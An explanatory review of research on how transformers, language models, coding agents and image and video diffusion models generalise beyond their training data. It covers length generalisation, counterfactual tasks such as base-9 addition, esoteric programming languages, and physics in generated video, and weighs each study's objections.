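One theoretical analysis considers an idealised learner that is given the correct output for every input up to half of some maximum length. From all the transformers that fit these outputs, the learner selects nearly the simplest, by a measure that also penalises attention between distant positions. If the maximum length is large enough, the selected transformer is correct up to that length for a certain class of tasks. Solutions to these tasks can use positions only locally, for example to look at the previous token, or in a repeating pattern, such as every second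 token.

The proof works by elimination. The limit on complexity leaves only a finite number of possible algorithms. Each wrong one must fail on some input, so the learner rejects it once the training examples are long enough to include that input. Eventually, only algorithms that are right at every length remain.

Huang and colleagues also proved that some tasks lie outside the class, including adding numbers of any length and copying arbitrary text. If one person has the first half of an input and another has the second half, then for any task in the class, the first person can send the second everything needed in a short message. Doubling the length of the input adds only a fixed number of bits to that message. But to check whether two texts are identical, the first person has to send their whole text, so doubling its length doubles the message.

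To test the theory, the researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Out of 17 artificial languages, the transformers succeeded on the 13 that the theory classed as learnable and failed on the other four. One of the tasks they failed was to decide whether the last letter other than e is a b in a sequence of the letters a, b and e. A person could easily do this at any length by reading backwards.

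The guarantee assumes perfect knowledge of all short inputs and doesn't specify how long the training examples must be. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), more examples make it clearer which function the data come from, but the length of the examples determines how far beyond them the model can extrapolate, so a few long examples can be more useful than many short ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) adds that larger models and more examples often make little difference to length generalisation, even when they reliably lower the loss.

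### Scratchpads, loops and tools

Both accounts describe what a transformer can do in a fixed number of layers. A transformer that writes intermediate results in a scratchpad, much like a chain of thought, can run the same layers again for every token and read what it has already written. Zhou and colleagues trained models to write down whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and most models trained on sequences of more than about 35 tokens then succeeded on sequences of 50. But a badly designed scratchpad can lower accuracy on longer inputs, as it did when the task was to find the most common token, which the models could already do without one.

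A transformer can also run the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), models that did this generalised to longer inputs better than the alternatives on tasks such as addition and copying, for which ordinary transformers have no known simple solution.

Most of these experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on one task. But large models have seen numbers and texts of many lengths, and reasoning models can write very long chains of thought. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) cites reported solutions to open problems, such as OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as evidence that they can compose steps in new ways. It also points out that the number of steps an ordinary question requires is hard to determine, because it depends on what the model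 has memorised from its training data and what it has to work out.

The same work reports that reasoning on unfamiliar problems can still collapse as the number of steps grows, and that tools reduce this collapse. For example, a multiplication program works as well for three hundred digits as for three and makes no random slips, so a model that can run code needs to write only a few familiar lines, however long the numbers are. Tools help less when the problem has to be broken into steps in a new way, because the model must find the procedure before it can write the program.

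## Language models on altered versions of familiar tasks

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one convention changed, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the answer is 100, because 7 + 2 makes nine, which is written as 0 with 1 carried, and the next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes nine. If a model's accuracy drops when only the base changes, researchers take this as evidence that its skill depends partly on the familiar case.

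That conclusion holds only if the altered task is no harder in itself and the model understood the change. Wu and colleagues tested understanding separately with simple questions about the new convention, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9. GPT-4 got 90 percent of these base-9 questions right but only 23.4 percent of the sums, so it could usually count in base 9 even when it could not add.

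Addition was one of the 11 tasks in the study. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on some of the others when it was told to think step by step.

| Task | Changed convention | Familiar version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what a Python program returns | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
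| Give coordinates of objects in a room | North and south swapped | 98% | 71% |
| Give coordinates of objects in a room | All directions turned by 180° | 98% | 9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Find the third card in the game SET | One rule reversed | 100% | 61% |

GPT-4 correctly answered at least 90 percent of the comprehension questions for each of these changes. In chess, it always gave the pieces' correct starting positions, but its accuracy in judging openings was barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

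### Whether the altered task is harder

A lower score could simply mean that the altered task is harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base-9 sums have more digits on average, but the difference is small. Of all pairs of two-digit numbers, 61.1 percent have a three-digit sum in base 9, compared with 60.0 percent in base 10. Carrying from the units column is slightly less common in base 9 (44.4 percent of pairs, compared with 45 percent in base 10).

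Comparisons among the unfamiliar bases give better evidence. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. GPT-4 scored 74.0 percent in base 16 and 56.5 percent in base 11, although base 16 has five more digits. With 16 worked examples, it scored 99.9 percent in base 8 but 88.4 percent in base 9. Difficulty can't easily explain this pattern, but how often each base appears in the training data can.

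When the numbers being added grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 83.4 percent in base 10, but from 74.0 to 9.1 percent in base 16. With four-digit numbers, it was no longer more accurate in base 16 than in base 9, so familiarity with a base did not give it a reliable procedure for adding in that base.

The objection is stronger for other tasks. A musician asked for the seventh note of a melody in an unusual key may recall the note in the original key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues reply that needing the extra step may show reliance on the original key. That is fair, but it means the drop in accuracy reflects both this reliance and the difficulty of the extra step.

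The paper concludes that general procedures and familiar cases both contribute to performance. GPT-4 did better than chance on most altered tasks, and models that were better at the familiar version of a task were usually better at the altered one too. This conclusion has held up better than the percentages, which describe models that could not work through a long chain of thought. A reasoning model can convert the numbers in an unfamiliar sum to base 10, add them, and convert the result back, as in the base-7 example, so a correct answer no longer implies that it can add directly in the other base.

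### Altered alphabets and human controls

Wu and colleagues did not test people. They suggested that people might also do worse under unfamiliar conditions if they had little time, but not if they had enough to think and revise. Without a human comparison, a model's drop in performance is hard to interpret, because some altered tasks may be harder for people too.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested people as well as language models on letter-string analogies. If "abcd" changes to "abce", what should "ijkl" change to? The last letter moves one place along the alphabet, so the answer is "ijkm". The researchers then altered the alphabet. If e and m swap places, for example, "abcd" changes to "abcm" and "ijkl" changes to "ijke". They also used alphabets of arbitrary symbols, which have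 no familiar order.

People still did well with the altered alphabets, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. This is stronger evidence than a drop in the models' accuracy alone, because the new alphabets made the task only slightly harder for people, if at all.

The same extra work may still have been harder for the models than for people. Finding the letter after l in a shuffled alphabet requires locating l in a list and moving one place along. People can do this by looking, but a language model has to do it through its internal processing of tokens. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) made this objection in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. When they let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, which could look up positions in the list, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

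Models working without tools did perform worse, but this did not show that they could not form the analogy. GPT-4 had to choose the right relation before it could write code to apply it. A test with an altered alphabet measures both the ability to form the analogy and the ability to look up letters, and the models were apparently weaker at the lookup.

### When the right answer is improbable

A familiar rule can also be harder to apply when its correct output is unusual. The tasks McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used to study this in *Embers of Autoregression* included a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". GPT-4 decoded messages correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was improbable. The rule was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference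 in accuracy.

A model trained to predict text learns which words usually occur together, and these learned probabilities can outweigh uncertain evidence from the cipher. Suppose the model's decoding favours the correct word "cot" over "cat" by 4 to 1, but "cat" is 20 times as probable in that sentence. The combined odds then favour "cat" by 5 to 1. If the decoding were certain, the word probabilities would make no difference, so the effect shows that the model decodes unreliably as well as that it prefers common text.

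This preference helps in most uses, in the same way that it helps a person reading bad handwriting to guess a word from the rest of the sentence. But it causes errors when the task is to reproduce the input exactly, even when the input is odd.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. Training on reasoning had raised accuracy on the cipher for both probable and improbable answers, but it still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable.

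*Semantic Deception* (2025) gives one example, from a later model, of familiar content apparently interfering with a calculation. OpenAI's o3 correctly worked out that it had to add 34825 and 6071, but answered 9496 instead of 40896. The summary of its chain of thought also mentioned Paris, in response to a question about the capital of France. The paper calls this a single data point, and one example can't establish how often o3 makes such mistakes or whether Paris caused this one. The o1-preview results are much better evidence that the effect persisted in reasoning models, though they don't measure its size in 2026 models.

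### Changing a word problem

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested models on smaller changes. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated many versions of each. A model that has learned the method should do equally well on every version, but accuracy varied. It tended to fall when the numbers changed or when extra steps made the problem longer.

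Some variation is inevitable. A model that solves 90 percent of such problems in the long run will score between about 84 and 96 percent on most sets of 100, because the standard deviation is 3 percentage points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

Changing the numbers in a problem may make the arithmetic harder, and longer problems give a model more chances to make a mistake. A small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model had memorised the original problems.

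Performance fell much further, by up to 65 percent, when the researchers added a statement that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. Suppose Maya picks 30 pears on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, and six of Tuesday's pears are rather small. She still has 70 pears, but models often subtracted the six. They seem to have followed a shortcut of using every number given, since numbers in school problems nearly always have a use. Chance or harder arithmetic would not easily explain the error.

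The result is evidence that the models of 2024 often handled the details of a problem according to its usual form. One could object that people normally mention things for a reason, so a reader might suspect that the small pears should not count. But nothing in the question asks for large pears only, and a careful reader would notice this.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar weakness in small models after reinforcement learning. It tested them on questions with premises that contradict what they had learned. A model with seven billion weights scored 74.8 percent on the comparison questions and 41.2 percent on the altered ones, and a model with three billion fell from 64.2 to 36.0 percent. The study attributes the drops to models reciting known facts instead of using the new premise. Leading models are far larger and may follow unusual premises more reliably.

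### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Altered tasks usually keep the difficulty constant and change how familiar the task is. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) did almost the reverse, giving reasoning models steadily larger versions of well-known puzzles. Accuracy held up on small puzzles, then collapsed to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had room for longer ones.

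One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. Lawsen (2025) objected to this requirement in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author, because a model may be able to apply the method but reach its output limit before finishing the answer.

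The limit was 64,000 tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens, the numbers are as follows.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Failures with 13 or more disks therefore provide no evidence about reasoning. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they could write one. Lawsen also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution, yet the study counted the models' answers as failures.

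These objections do not fully explain the failures. The models already failed with about ten disks, when the answer should have fitted easily, and they did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm. But solving the puzzle with ten disks takes at least 1,023 moves, and every move has to be correct. A model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right will produce a perfect list only about 36 percent of the time if it never corrects an error.

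The finding that holds up is narrower than the original title suggests. Reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure by writing down every step, even when they were given the procedure. The puzzles that were unsolvable or had answers longer than the token limit should not count as evidence of anything else. The result is also a poor predictor of what a model can do with tools.

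### Chains of thought in an artificial alphabet

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on short strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models learned two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA.

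Each task applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer. It was right every time on combinations from training. In the most informative test, the researchers trained it on three of the four combinations and tested it on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. It got 0.01 percent of the test examples completely right.

The model often wrote the correct intermediate string and then applied the wrong operation to it, following the most similar combination from its training. The few correct answers may have been accidents. For example, both operations turn ANAN into NANA, so the wrong one still gives the right answer. This is true of only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006 percent, which rounds to 0.01 percent.

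In another test, the models trained on one order of the two operations and then had to use the reverse order. All the final answers were right and all the intermediate strings were wrong. The order makes no difference to the result:

- Replace the letters, then move the first: ABCD → NOPQ → OPQN
- Move the first letter, then replace them: ABCD → BCDA → OPQN

The models had kept using the old order. Checking only the answers would have suggested perfect generalisation.

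Zhao and colleagues also changed the length of the strings and the format of the prompts. Models trained only on four-letter strings got none right with three or five letters, because they tried to produce chains of the length used in training. Random changes to the prompt also lowered accuracy, especially when they affected the letters or the names of the operations.

Some of these failures were unavoidable. A model trained only on replacing letters was tested on moving them, but nothing in its training data specified what the name of the second operation meant. Training on strings of a single length also does little to make a model learn a rule that works for every length. The fair test is the one with three out of four combinations, but it covers a very narrow set of tasks.

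Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a bound on the average loss. Apart from a term for limited samples, it is:

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + 2B\,\Delta$$

Here B is the largest possible loss, and Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of examples. If the training and test distributions have no examples in common, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, so it excludes no possible loss.

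The researchers later repeated the tests with two much larger pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which they fine-tuned on the artificial tasks.

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations from training | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Three operations after training on two | 0% | 0.26% |
| Noise in 5% of the prompt | 32.30% | 9.96% |

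This answers the objection that only tiny models fail. But the researchers first trained both models to produce one narrow kind of chain, so it does not show that chains of thought are generally a mirage. Explaining the two operations in plain language would be a different test, in which the model could draw on the rest of its training. Models of 8 and 14 billion weights are also modest by 2026 standards. The results still show that a written chain can be wrong when the answer is right, and that training on a few fixed forms of reasoning may not produce a procedure that works on others.

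### Little-used programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested far more capable models by changing the programming language and keeping the problems the same. Its 80 problems range from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, such as finding the longest increasing subsequence. Five leading models had to solve them in esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or intellectual exercises. Programs in Shakespeare look like plays, and programs in Whitespace use only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Brainfuck has eight commands for changing numbers on a memory tape, and a simple program that prints the letter A consists of 65 plus signs and a full stop.

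The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, with a manual in the prompt, the highest score was 11.2 percent. GPT-5.4 scored this in Befunge-98, whose programs run in different directions across a grid. It had up to five attempts at each problem and saw error messages after each attempt. No model solved a problem in these languages above the easiest of the four difficulty levels. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. An earlier version of the study, on the EsoLang-Bench website, reported a best overall score of 3.8 percent, compared with about 90 percent in Python.

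The objection about difficulty is serious here because the designers of these languages made them awkward on purpose. Sharma and Chopra count this awkwardness as part of what makes the languages unfamiliar. They reply that leading models can now solve olympiad problems, so difficulty alone should not reduce scores to nearly zero. But a model can be excellent at geometry and still lose track of a pointer in a Brainfuck program thousands of characters long. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that separating the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity would require inventing a language of matched complexity and varying how much of it appears in the training data.

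The token limit is less likely to explain these failures than it was for the Tower of Hanoi. Each response could be up to 32,000 tokens long, and the models failed even on many easy problems. Most of the programs GPT-5.4 wrote in Whitespace and in Unlambda, a language built from functions that act on other functions, contained basic syntax errors and never ran.

Later in 2026, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported very different results on the same problems, this time using coding agents. The agents' harness let them edit files and run programs. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. An agent could run unlimited trials and keep useful code for later problems. It had three chances to submit each solution, and received only the number of hidden tests passed. The table compares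 GPT-5.4's results in the two studies and gives the number of public GitHub projects tagged with each language; Python has 684,596.

| Language | Projects on GitHub | Up to five attempts | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

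The agent averaged 99.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9 percent. GPT-5.4 could therefore do more in these languages than the earlier scores showed. The table also gives reason to doubt that scarcity fully explains those scores. Befunge-98 is rarer than Whitespace on GitHub, but GPT-5.4 did much better in it. GPT-5.4 also solved more problems in Shakespeare than in Whitespace, although Shakespeare has less than a tenth as many projects.

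The strongest agents often avoided writing the difficult languages by hand and instead wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. They used this method, called metaprogramming, without any suggestion in the prompt. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck itself and failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. Python let it name memory positions and reuse code for common operations, so it no longer had to keep track of every detail in its chain of thought.

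When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. These scores, about 35 percent, are still far above the 6.2 percent from the earlier study, so being able to run and revise programs helped even without Python. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust also worked, so the models could do the difficult part in a familiar language other than Python.

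Models thus still do worse on the unfamiliar form when they have to write Brainfuck directly, although part of the gap must come from how hard Brainfuck is to write. A human programmer would probably also want a program to generate the code, but neither study tested people. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the languages are much rarer than ordinary ones, not that they were wholly new to the models.

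Weaker agents did not find the same workaround. Six agents scored between 73.0 and 79.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test that uses real Python projects, but their averages in the esoteric languages ranged from 11.3 to 99.7 percent. Sharma and colleagues tried to help three of the weaker agents in Brainfuck, first with written advice about generators and then with working Python code for building generators. The code contained no solutions to the problems.

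| Agent | Problems solved without help | With written advice | With advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the method once somebody had built the tools for it, but telling them about it was not enough. Haiku could hardly use the tools, and more trial runs didn't help.

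## Image and video models outside their training data

A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Real diffusion models produce new images, so they must fall short of that minimum in a way that yields sensible pictures.

### Why perfect training would only produce copies

Subtracting the noise that a diffusion network predicts from a noisy image gives an estimate of the clean one, so the network is a denoiser. As Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is a weighted average of all the images that could have been the clean one. If the only candidates are the training images xᵢ, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the ideal estimate for a noisy image y is:

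$$\hat{x}(y) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y - x_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This has the same form as the ideal learner for a few regression tasks, with training images in place of training tasks. Suppose each "image" is a single number and the training set contains only −1 and +1. For a noisy value of 0.2, the ideal denoiser gives these estimates:

| Noise (σ) | Weight of −1 | Weight of +1 | Estimate |
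|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The estimate of 0.66 is not a training value, but it changes during generation. The sample moves towards the current estimate as the noise level falls, and +1 receives more weight as the sample approaches it. The sample therefore ends up on one of the two training values. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe the same feedback for whole images in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*.

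### When separately trained models agree

Networks trained on few images copy them. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then had both generate images from the same random noise. With up to 100 training images, each network produced near-copies of them. With 1,000, the results resembled distorted training images. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which did not resemble anything in either training set.

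Copying can't explain this agreement, because the networks had no training images in common. But two networks of the same design could make the same mistakes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore checked accuracy separately, on artificial images for which they knew roughly what the best denoiser would do. The networks were close to optimal on images made of smooth regions with smooth outlines. On some other kinds of image, they left in wave-like patterns that an optimal denoiser would have removed. The researchers conclude that the networks have an inductive bias towards such patterns, and that this bias suits photographs. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this account for convolutional networks, but transformers do not appear to share the bias.

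The length of training also affects whether a diffusion model generalises. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the time networks take to start producing good images doesn't depend on the size of the training set, but the time they take to start memorising grows in proportion to it. A larger training set therefore leaves a longer period in which to stop training and keep a model that generalises. Above a certain number of images, which depends on the model, memorisation never starts. The transformers that learned to count tokens before they specialised in their training topics went through a similar sequence.

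### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli worked out what a convolutional network produces instead of copies. They assume two restrictions. The first is locality, which means that the network adjusts each pixel using only a small patch of the image around it. The second is equivariance, which means that it applies the same rule at every position. The best denoiser that obeys both restrictions is again a weighted average, but each pixel now has its own:

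$$\hat{x}(p) = \sum_{q} w_q\, c_q, \qquad w_q \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y_p - q \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here q ranges over every patch of every training image, c_q is the pixel at the centre of q, and y_p is the noisy patch around pixel p. As the noise falls, each pixel converges to the centre pixel of one training patch, and distant pixels can converge to the centres of patches from different images. The resulting mosaic can differ greatly from every training image as a whole, even though all its patches resemble training patches.

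The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. Every pixel in a finished image must be black or white and match the majority colour of the 3-by-3 patch around it. Vertical stripes satisfy this rule if each is at least two pixels wide. On a 32-by-32 image whose edges wrap round, vertical stripes alone allow about 4.9 million different images.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave it the same starting noise as trained networks and compared the results image by image. They used handwritten digits, clothes, small photographs and faces. The median r², the share of variation in the pixels that the theory accounted for, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the data and the network. They had to calibrate only the patch size, which they measured in the trained networks. The patch size shrank during generation to less than about five pixels.

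The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, two distant parts of the picture can each turn into a leg, because neither can affect the other.

Many image models also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. For one such model, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the unrestricted ideal denoiser. Its pictures often looked as if a coherent object had emerged from the predicted mosaic. The theory is therefore convincing for small convolutional networks but only a partial account of larger models, and it does not cover text prompts.

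### New combinations of shape, colour and size

People usually ask image models to combine concepts, such as "blue" and "triangle", rather than patches. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using pictures of a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small. They trained the model on four of the eight combinations: large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles. The model received a code for the three attributes instead of a text prompt, so a misunderstood sentence could not cause an error.

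The model learned to produce all the missing combinations. It learned its training combinations first, then those that differed from them in one attribute, and finally the small blue triangle, which differs from its nearest training combinations in two. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis chose their four combinations in the same way, but their transformer never succeeded with two changed attributes. Its task was harder in one respect, because it had to work out how an action would change an input image.

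In experiments by Okawa and colleagues, the ability to combine attributes appeared suddenly. They measured accuracy by multiplying the probabilities that shape, colour and size were each right. A model with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05 scores only about 0.05, and the score jumps when it learns the last attribute. This measure is reasonable because an image with one wrong attribute doesn't match the request, but it can make gradual learning look abrupt. When one attribute value was rare in the training data, the model needed considerably more training to use it in new combinations.

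Larger models combine concepts less predictably. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model from 2022, could produce lizards and goldfish in new colours, but when asked for a panda in an unusual colour, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead. Okawa and colleagues suggest that the model had never trained on pandas of different colours. If so, its data contained little evidence that a panda's colour can vary independently of its shape. *LINA* (2025) reports that image models similarly fell back on familiar arrangements when asked for unusual spatial and causal ones.

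### How often a concept appears

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much the performance of models trained on web data depends on how often a concept appears in that data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted how often each appeared in both an image and its caption in five training datasets. They compared these counts with the scores of 10 versions of CLIP, which matches images with text, and 24 image generators.

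Scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency f:

$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Suppose a model scores 40 percent on concepts with 1,000 training examples and 50 percent on those with 10,000. Reaching 60 percent on a concept would take 100,000 examples, and reaching 70 percent would take a million.

Models might do better on frequent concepts merely because the training data contain near-copies of the test images. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues took a collection of 200 million images, removed the 50 million most similar to the test images, and trained CLIP on the rest. The trend remained, as it did in an experiment with entirely synthetic data.

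The evidence is stronger for CLIP than for image generators. The main results for generators use an automatic rating of how attractive the pictures are, and an attractive picture can still show the wrong thing. But Udandarao and colleagues report similar trends for human ratings and for how well pictures match their prompts. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the slope may differ in current ones.

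The study mostly concerns density shift, because the concepts were in the training data but appeared with very different frequencies. It is good evidence that a model's success on a common concept shouldn't be called "zero-shot" if that means needing no examples. It doesn't measure whether models can combine concepts in new ways.

### Simulated motion and collisions

Video models also have to learn rules about how things change over time. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on simulated videos of simple shapes to test whether the models could learn such rules. In the easiest case, a ball moved sideways at a constant speed, and the model had to continue the video after three frames. Other videos showed two balls colliding or one ball falling in a curve.

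For speeds and sizes within the trained range, the largest model in the main comparison had an average velocity error of 0.012. This was nearly perfect, since measuring velocity from the simulator's own videos gave an error of 0.010. Outside the range, the model's error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range, which for a medium-sized model was 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

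The models only had to keep the ball moving at a constant speed. To find out what they did instead, Kang and colleagues left gaps in the range of speeds in the training data. One model trained only on speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0. When the opening frames showed a speed in between, the ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the trained ranges, much as the ideal denoiser ends up on −1 or +1. When the gap was narrower, the model kept the ball at its initial speed for most of the missing speeds.

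In the collision videos, errors were small when the balls' two speeds lay inside the convex hull of the trained speeds, and large outside it. The hull is a good guide to error here, where only two numbers matter, though Balestriero and colleagues had found it a poor one for photographs described by hundreds of numbers.

Kang and colleagues found that a video model trained on fast balls moving right tended to speed up slow ones. When they added mirror-image videos to the training data, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction after the opening frames. They concluded that the model imitates the most similar training case instead of applying a physical law.

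They also tested which attributes determine similarity to the training examples. When a model trained on red balls and blue squares was given opening frames showing a blue ball, the ball turned into a blue square. Likewise, a red square turned into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases, so colour took priority over shape. Comparisons of other pairs of attributes gave the order of priority as colour, size, velocity, then shape. The order may depend on the values chosen, since these tests used two clearly different colours and extreme sizes and speeds. But shape's low rank fits the common complaint that objects in generated videos change shape.

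The models did much better on new combinations of objects. In a more complex simulation, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues set aside ten for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos broke physical laws.

| Combinations in training | Abnormal videos, trained combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
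|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

All three models trained for the same number of steps, so longer training does not explain the improvement, but the larger training sets also contained more videos. A smaller model trained on 60 combinations still produced abnormal videos 24 percent of the time. Each test combination also differed by only one object from at least seven of the 60 training combinations, so the 10 percent figure applies to scenes only slightly different from those in training.

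Kang and colleagues trained their models from scratch on simple shapes, and the largest had 456 million weights. Some outcomes were impossible to predict from the picture, for example when the widths of a ball and a gap were within a pixel of each other. A later test, *ACWM-Phys* (2026), found that failure outside the training range depends on the kind of motion. Picture similarity was almost unchanged for pushing a cube and moving a simple jointed arm, but performance fell further for soft objects, particles and movements with many independent parts. A similarity score can miss a small error in motion when most of the picture is background, so the cube and arm results may somewhat overstate performance.

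### Video models on tasks they were not trained for

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind drew a much more optimistic conclusion in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave Google's Veo 3 an opening image and an instruction, for example to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one, and checked the resulting video. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they assessed informally and seven that they scored. The table shows some of the scores.

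| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Outline the edges in a photograph | 0.77 | 0.90 (specialised model) |
| Colour in each separate object | 0.74 | 0.73 (Google's image editor Nano Banana) |
| Line up all the animals in a picture | up to 93% | about chance (Veo 2) |
| Solve a 5-by-5 maze | 78% | 14% (Veo 2) |
| Complete analogies based on reflection or rotation | below chance | below chance (Veo 2) |

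Except for the analogies, these results are the best of ten attempts. If attempts were independent and all mazes equally hard, a model that solved a maze about one time in seven would reach 78 percent in ten attempts. The improvement over Veo 2 is still impressive, because Veo 2 also had ten attempts and came out only about half a year earlier.

It is harder to judge whether the tasks were new. Wiedemer and colleagues claim that nobody trained Veo explicitly for them, but its training videos could still have contained many mazes and colouring exercises. Veo separated objects better against a green background than a white one (0.74 versus 0.66), and the researchers suggest that green screens in its training data may be the reason.

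The system also includes a language model that rewrites prompts, and this language model may have solved some tasks, such as the Sudokus, before the video model began. Wiedemer and colleagues checked this for mazes, symmetry and robot navigation. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, could not reliably solve these tasks from the picture alone. This makes the language model a much less likely explanation for the maze result.

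Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, generating six videos for each case. The model did well when a task needed only a short, simple movement or a clearly visible object. It nearly always failed on long routes with many branches, and it often produced impossible shapes when it had to fold or assemble something. The researchers conclude that such models are not yet reliable on their own.

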